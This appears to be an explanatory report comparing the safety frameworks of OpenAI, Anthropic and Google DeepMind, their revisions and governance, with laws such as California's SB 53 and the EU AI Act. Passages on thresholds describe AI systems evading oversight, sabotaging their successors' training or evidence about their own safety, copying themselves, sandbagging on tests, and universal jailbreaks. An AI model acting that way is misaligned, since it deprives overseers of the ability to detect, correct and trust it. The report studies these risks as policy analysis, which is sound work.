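# Voluntary risk assessment and staged deployment commitments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared with binding law

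## The three companies, their safety frameworks and the laws that now apply

OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. These are some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. Each company has published a safety framework, which describes how it tests its models for severe risks and under what conditions it will train, use or release them. No law required the first versions of these frameworks, but since July 2023 legislators have passed four laws that cover some of the same subjects: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Senate Bill 315 and the European Union's AI Act.

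Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three have much the same basic design. The company describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could become seriously dangerous. It tests its models against that threshold and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. Safeguards include filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring, and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

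### Frontier models and the risks they pose

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the set of frontier models changes with every major release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) uses a similar definition, covering general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Laws usually set the threshold by the computing power used in training, because a developer can measure it.

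All three frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for them. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its "research categories", areas it studies but does not yet track with mature tests.

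The companies agree less about cyberattack. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's upper threshold as applying to a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no cyberattack threshold, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists cyber operations among the threats an earlier version covered.

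Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they cannot detect or stop it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), concern begins when a model can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model in daily use could tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety.

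The companies also worry about automated AI research because, if models build better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to test the results, and the other dangers would arrive sooner. Google DeepMind sets one threshold at a model that can replace any team of its researchers working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is a model that could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

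Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. It labels the threshold exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now deals with it through other rules, including restrictions on political campaigning with its products.

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) gave figures for how severe an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The 2026 version has no such figures. In it, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory definitions to other documents.

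OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the risks the company tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion largely explains why a developer has to judge a model before releasing it. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them, and Google DeepMind points out that whoever holds the weights may be able to strip out the safeguards. A model that stays on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, but one successful misuse of it could still do permanent harm.

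Before release, outsiders can examine a model only if the company lets them. Some of the danger comes from internal deployment, the company's own use of a model before releasing it or without releasing it at all. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for models that reach its upper level, "Critical".

The judgement is hard to make. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It therefore matters who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

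### Voluntary commitments and binding requirements

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. A binding requirement is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with a penalty or an order. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary in the first sentence of the introduction.

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a promise it made voluntarily. If a customer writes the promise into a contract, breaking it is a breach of contract. In many countries, a business that misleads the public about its products risks a case under consumer-protection law. A legislature can also attach a legal duty to the promise itself, as California did in SB 53. In the passage that METR quotes, the law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state prescribes the topics, including how the developer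 defines and assesses its thresholds, but the developer chooses much of the content and then has a legal duty to follow it.

This makes it important to know which document contains a promise. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the risks it considers most serious and handles the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI has made a similar split. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

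OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote with legal obligations in mind, is broader in one respect than the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote voluntarily. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

### From the White House to Seoul

The promises began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are separate from the White House Accord that companies signed in September 2026. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies pledged to test the security of their systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing.

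The full text appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* and contains eight commitments. For every major public release within its scope, a company promised red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave. The testers were to give significant attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- what a model can do when connected to tools and physical systems
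- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies promised to publish a report with each significant new release, describing the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of the adversarial testing. These reports are now routine. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and Google calls its model cards.

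The July text committed companies to testing and reporting, but it set no threshold or test result that would oblige them to hold a model back. A company could therefore meet every commitment and still release a dangerous model. The commitments on particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already released (the text's examples of released models included GPT-4 and Claude 2), so a company behind the leaders could release its best model yet without triggering them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a revised text from September, closed that gap by comparing a new model with the same company's previous best.

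In both versions, the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The companies' own frameworks added the missing link between test results and decisions. METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* as preparation for risks beyond those of the models then in use.

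These policies rely mainly on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will do this before going further". A company can make a demanding promise of this kind years before it has to act on it, and nobody learns how firm the promise is until a model reaches the threshold.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the British and South Korean governments turned this approach into an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to it at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, including the three discussed here and firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

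The Seoul commitments were considerably more demanding than the White House ones. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and give specific examples. They also agreed to say in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If no measure could keep the risk below the threshold, they committed not to develop or deploy the model at all.

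They also promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out these commitments, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics played in checking them. A company could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Even then, it was to share more detail with trusted parties, including its home government, again "as appropriate".

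The weakness of the voluntary commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. The commitments include no penalty for a company that ignores them.

Some who welcomed the agreement already saw it as a first step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the AI company xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

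Compliance with even the simplest Seoul promise, to publish a framework, was patchy. By December 2025, well after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of those twelve were original signatories. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on METR's list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit opened.

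### The current documents

All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic has done so most often, and its July 2026 text is the ninth version. The table gives the latest version of each framework and the risks for which the company has defined a threshold.

| Company | Safety framework | First version | Latest version | Risks with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (loss of control); automated research |
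| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | 2, dated 15 April 2025; still in use on 1 September 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement (automated AI research) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, published 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |

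OpenAI's entry is the most likely to change. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had heightened the company's concern: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. Two weeks later OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet that level, still citing the April 2025 version of the framework.

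## What kinds of promise the companies made, and how they rewrote them

The frameworks mix promises of very different strength. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that it "will" do some things, that it "will strive" to do others, and that any frontier developer "should" do the rest. The table below orders the kinds of promise roughly from firmest to loosest, with examples from that policy and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in the first row, is Anthropic's name for a package of filters, access limits and security controls that it first applied in May 2025.

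| Kind of promise | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | Now, whatever competitors do | Anthropic: "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" |
| Procedural duty | On a schedule or at a set step | Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" |
| If-then commitment | When a model reaches a threshold | OpenAI, for a Critical model without specified safeguards: "halt further development" |
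| Promise that depends on competitors | When rivals are far behind, or equally careful | Anthropic: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Public goal | The company tries, and reports whether it succeeded | Anthropic, on its safety roadmap: "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Recommendation to others | Never, for the company alone | Anthropic: "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become much likelier |

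A procedural duty is easy to check, but it puts no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic could publish every Risk Report on time and state in each one that the risk was high. An if-then commitment does set a limit, provided the company admits when the condition has been met and keeps the response it promised, but several of the rewrites changed that response.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

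Versions 1.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from September 2023 to February 2026, had one main if-then commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

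A footnote weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. In version 1.0, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, though it would then also press the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

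Version 2.0 also replaced several fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Under the earlier policy, a model that could copy itself and survive unaided would automatically have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. In Version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It gave practical reasons for these changes, including that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often rather than test better, and that new research could make fixed methods obsolete.

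ASL-3 includes protecting a model's weights against theft. Before version 2.2, the only insider threat that the standard explicitly left out was from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic made a small change, leaving out the threat from all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The timing was awkward because eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

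Anthropic argued that the broader protection did not match the dangers in question. In its biological weapons scenario, many people use an unguarded model, which they are more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) than through stolen weights. The few employees able to steal the weights would add little to that risk. For automated research, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

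The argument may well be right, but a company about to miss its own standard would have had good reason to publish the same argument in the same week, and outsiders had no way to tell whether that was happening.

### Version 3.0 and the problem of acting alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause. Version 3.0 splits the policy into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

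Anthropic presents this as a collective-action problem, in which each party acting alone does worse than if all acted together. The danger to society depends on what every frontier developer does. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy in advance because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

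Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them. The political climate had also turned against regulation.

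Some of the safeguards were probably more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale whose top level, Security Level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND describes that level as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

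Anthropic replaced the old promise with an appendix that sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what the company must do. A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Can it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
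| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises don't cover the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor only careful rivals, and nothing in the appendix requires it to wait. The two promises to delay also don't apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances too. Under the current wording, it "would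 strongly consider" doing so but is not required to.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already pose, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust is a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

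### The dispute over version 3.0

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later changed their minds. They worried mainly that dropping the promise to pause had made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while keeping it would have shown, at real cost to the company, that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but justifies release anyway would have neither effect.

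They also write that under the old policy Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow. Now it begins with less demanding ones and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The main safeguard affected is RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect weights against theft by state-level attackers and is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

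Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the biggest change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others hold that the commitments were stronger than "implied" suggests. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and the footnote allowed Anthropic to avoid one anyway. Still, they report that some people now trust the company less because it had let the promise look firmer than it was.

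On closer study they came to value two additions in particular: the Risk Reports, which explain why the company went ahead despite the risks it found, and the published roadmap of safety goals. In their view both make Anthropic more transparent and help to make up for the lost promise. They also thought dropping the promise openly was better than the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. The thresholds also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, since reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

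This is a good argument for dropping a promise nobody expected to hold, but a weaker one for the replacement Anthropic chose. Williams and Freund themselves list firmer commitments the company could have made alone with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They add that a company that believes it faces a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has. The new reports and goals still rely mostly on Anthropic's account of itself, and other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

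Later revisions have been mixed on that last point. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for the change.

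### OpenAI's removal of the "medium" ceiling

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set simple limits on releasing and developing models. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for persuasion and for autonomy, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. In one worked example, staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, so OpenAI must stop training it until safeguards can keep the score at "high".

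The version of 15 April 2025 has no such score. A model is labelled High or Critical if it reaches that threshold, and adding safeguards does not change the label. OpenAI may release a High model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

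OpenAI called its old method of rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". That seems fair, because a model that refuses dangerous questions scores low on such a test even if a determined user could get past the refusals. The company's reason for dropping the lower levels is harder to accept. It wrote that "low" and "medium" "were not operationally involved" in its work, yet "medium" was the ceiling for release. OpenAI (2025) had restated that ceiling as its current rule on 7 February, in an update for the Paris AI summit. Perhaps the company meant that, in practice, its staff needed to know only whether a model had reached "high".

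The categories changed as well:

- **Persuasion** left the framework. OpenAI argued that the problem needs solutions at the level of society and does not fit its definition of severe harm.
- **Nuclear and radiological threats** became a research category, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.
- **Model autonomy** was split up. Self-improvement remained a tracked risk, while a model's ability to survive and copy itself became a subject for research.

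Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with the removal of manipulation from the framework. OpenAI's argument for the removal fits ordinary propaganda better than the top risk level in its 2023 text, which describes a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. If such a model appeared, society would have little time to prepare a response.

Some procedural duties became weaker too. The 2023 text said independent third parties "will" audit the company's evaluations. The 2025 text provides for outside testing "when available and feasible" if OpenAI decides a release warrants it.

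*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, judged the new document clearly better than the old one. The new framework had a more sensible structure and dealt prominently with the danger of misaligned models inside the company, which the old one had covered in one sentence. But the analysis objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify the level of assurance required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

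### What OpenAI may do if a competitor is less careful

The 2025 version also introduced a clause on competitors. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
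- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune reported OpenAI's clause as a willingness to consider releasing critical-risk models if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not drop them. The requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge using the clause is useful, because it at least lets outsiders see when that happens.

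The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it seems to, because a more dangerous release by a competitor raises the existing risk and makes it easier to argue that one more system adds little. OpenAI makes that judgement itself. It also takes competitors' behaviour into account in ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, decides whether safeguards are good enough, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments". The requirement of public acknowledgement applies only when OpenAI uses the special clause.

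OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. In August 2026 OpenAI said the framework would "evolve" to bring together its training and deployment safeguards and reflect the abilities of future models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described its new measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

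OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, and does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 text by early December.

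### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind promised less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had less to take back. Version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, set out what the company would do if a model approached a threshold before safeguards were ready. It would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing the threshold without safeguards. The company described the whole framework as exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025.

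In version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind committed that once a model reached a threshold for misuse, it would make the model generally available only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) To protect weights from theft, the company only recommended a level of security for each threshold. Where safeguards would work only if everyone adopted them, it presented them as recommendations to the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. A year later Anthropic, which had earlier promised more, took much the same position.

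Version 3.0, of September 2025, strengthened the framework by adding the threshold for harmful manipulation and extending safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1, of April 2026, kept the manipulation threshold.

By the end of April 2025, all three frameworks allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not match them. OpenAI attached the most explicit conditions. Google DeepMind's wording was the broadest because it made adoption of the framework's protocols depend on what the rest of the field did.

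### Who may change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over the text. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give the public advance notice.

OpenAI's process gives one person more power. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or their delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and may act without them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards. The 2025 version does not repeat the 2023 requirement that anyone proposing a change set out the evidence for and against it.

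Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named internal councils to approve the company's response when a model came near a threshold, and assigned one of them to review how the framework was working. It did not set out a comparable procedure for amending the framework.

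## How each company assesses risk and decides what is acceptable

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different names for the stages of a risk assessment, but they do the work in roughly the same order:

1. Describe a route to serious harm, such as a terrorist using a model's advice to grow and spread a pathogen. The companies call this a threat model.
2. Set a capability threshold for that route.
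3. Test the model, trying hard enough to bring out its full ability.
4. Judge whether the model has reached the threshold.
5. If it has, add safeguards and try to defeat them.
6. Judge how much risk remains.
7. Decide whether to go on training the model, use it internally or release it.

### The thresholds

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and Critical if it creates "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

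Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability. It has defined two Tracked Capability Levels so far, one for weapons and one for loss of control.

The table uses terms close to each company's own. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

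| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives people with a basic relevant technical background enough extra help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Critical level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Tracked level: creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. Both include nuclear and radiological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
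| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without a person | No separate threshold | Lets a well-resourced team do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical level: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
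| Automated AI research | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Critical levels: has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates; or can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
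| Loss of control | None, though OpenAI studies related abilities | Tracked level: has enough situational awareness and stealth that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Has sensitive access, wide use and enough skill at acting alone and in secret that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Critical level (exploratory): changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None |

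The thresholds for automated research contain the most numbers, probably because a company can measure its own output, but the numbers differ between companies. If automation tripled the pace of progress at all three companies and kept it there, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would not have to halt development on grounds of speed, because its Critical level for speed requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind would probably have reached its lower research threshold, although the word "substantially" is open to interpretation.

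Anthropic's doubling also refers to progress, which is harder to double than researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

### When the companies test, and how hard they try

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Staff run lighter checks after further rounds of training to see whether this is the case. They may skip the full assessment when only a few trusted testers will get the model, provided an internal governance body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

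OpenAI tests the models covered by its framework during development and before deployment. Because it now releases models frequently, it relies on tests it can run often and checks those against occasional deeper studies.

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, but it publishes Risk Reports on a set schedule. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with any internal model that poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. For a significantly riskier internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk.

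Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, is difficult because a poor result may only mean that the testers gave up too early. Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the tools and computing time that later users might give them. It accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into finding a dangerous ability than it puts into testing, so it says its tests must err on the side of caution. For AI research, however, it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google itself, so it also counts its own pace of progress as evidence.

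Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels, to catch models that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the company decides that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to change the alert threshold.

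A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI finds this, it must either use better methods to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious, high estimate of it.

### Who decides

OpenAI produces one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

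Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model at a Critical Capability Level, but only an assessment of the remaining risk for a model at a Tracked Capability Level. In both cases, "the appropriate governance function" must find the risk acceptable before external release. For automated research and loss of control, the same rule covers high-risk internal uses. Version 3.1 does not identify the body or its members.

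Anthropic's staff draft the Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. In that case, Anthropic must explain what it knows about competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

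### One model under three frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could make different decisions based on the same test results. For example, a model might help biology graduates grow a known pathogen far more reliably than they could with a search engine, but give them little help in spreading it. The tests might also leave some doubt about how many graduates would succeed.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
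|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a threshold? | Probably High, because the test is whether a novice can create the threat | Depends on the expected harm: Critical level if severe, Tracked level if only significant | Perhaps not, because the user must also be able to deploy the weapon |
| What must happen before release? | Strong security and misuse safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | An acceptable remaining risk, plus a safety case at the Critical level | Anthropic keeps at least its ASL-3 protections in any case |
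| Must development stop? | No, but the model needs strong security during development | No, but the company must judge its security adequate | No |
| What if a competitor already offers a similar model with weak filters? | The Safety Advisory Group may count it as part of the existing risk | It counts towards accepting the release, and possibly towards accepting weaker security | The ASL-3 promise stands; the board and trust must approve if the comparison carries the argument |

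It now makes little practical difference to Anthropic whether such a model has crossed the threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, and that Anthropic applied filters, access controls and protection against theft. One advantage of such a fixed minimum is that the safeguards apply even when people disagree about the test results.

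OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines keep each new model from seeming harmless just because it is only slightly better than the last. Google DeepMind partly gives up this advantage later in the process, when it considers what other public models can already do.

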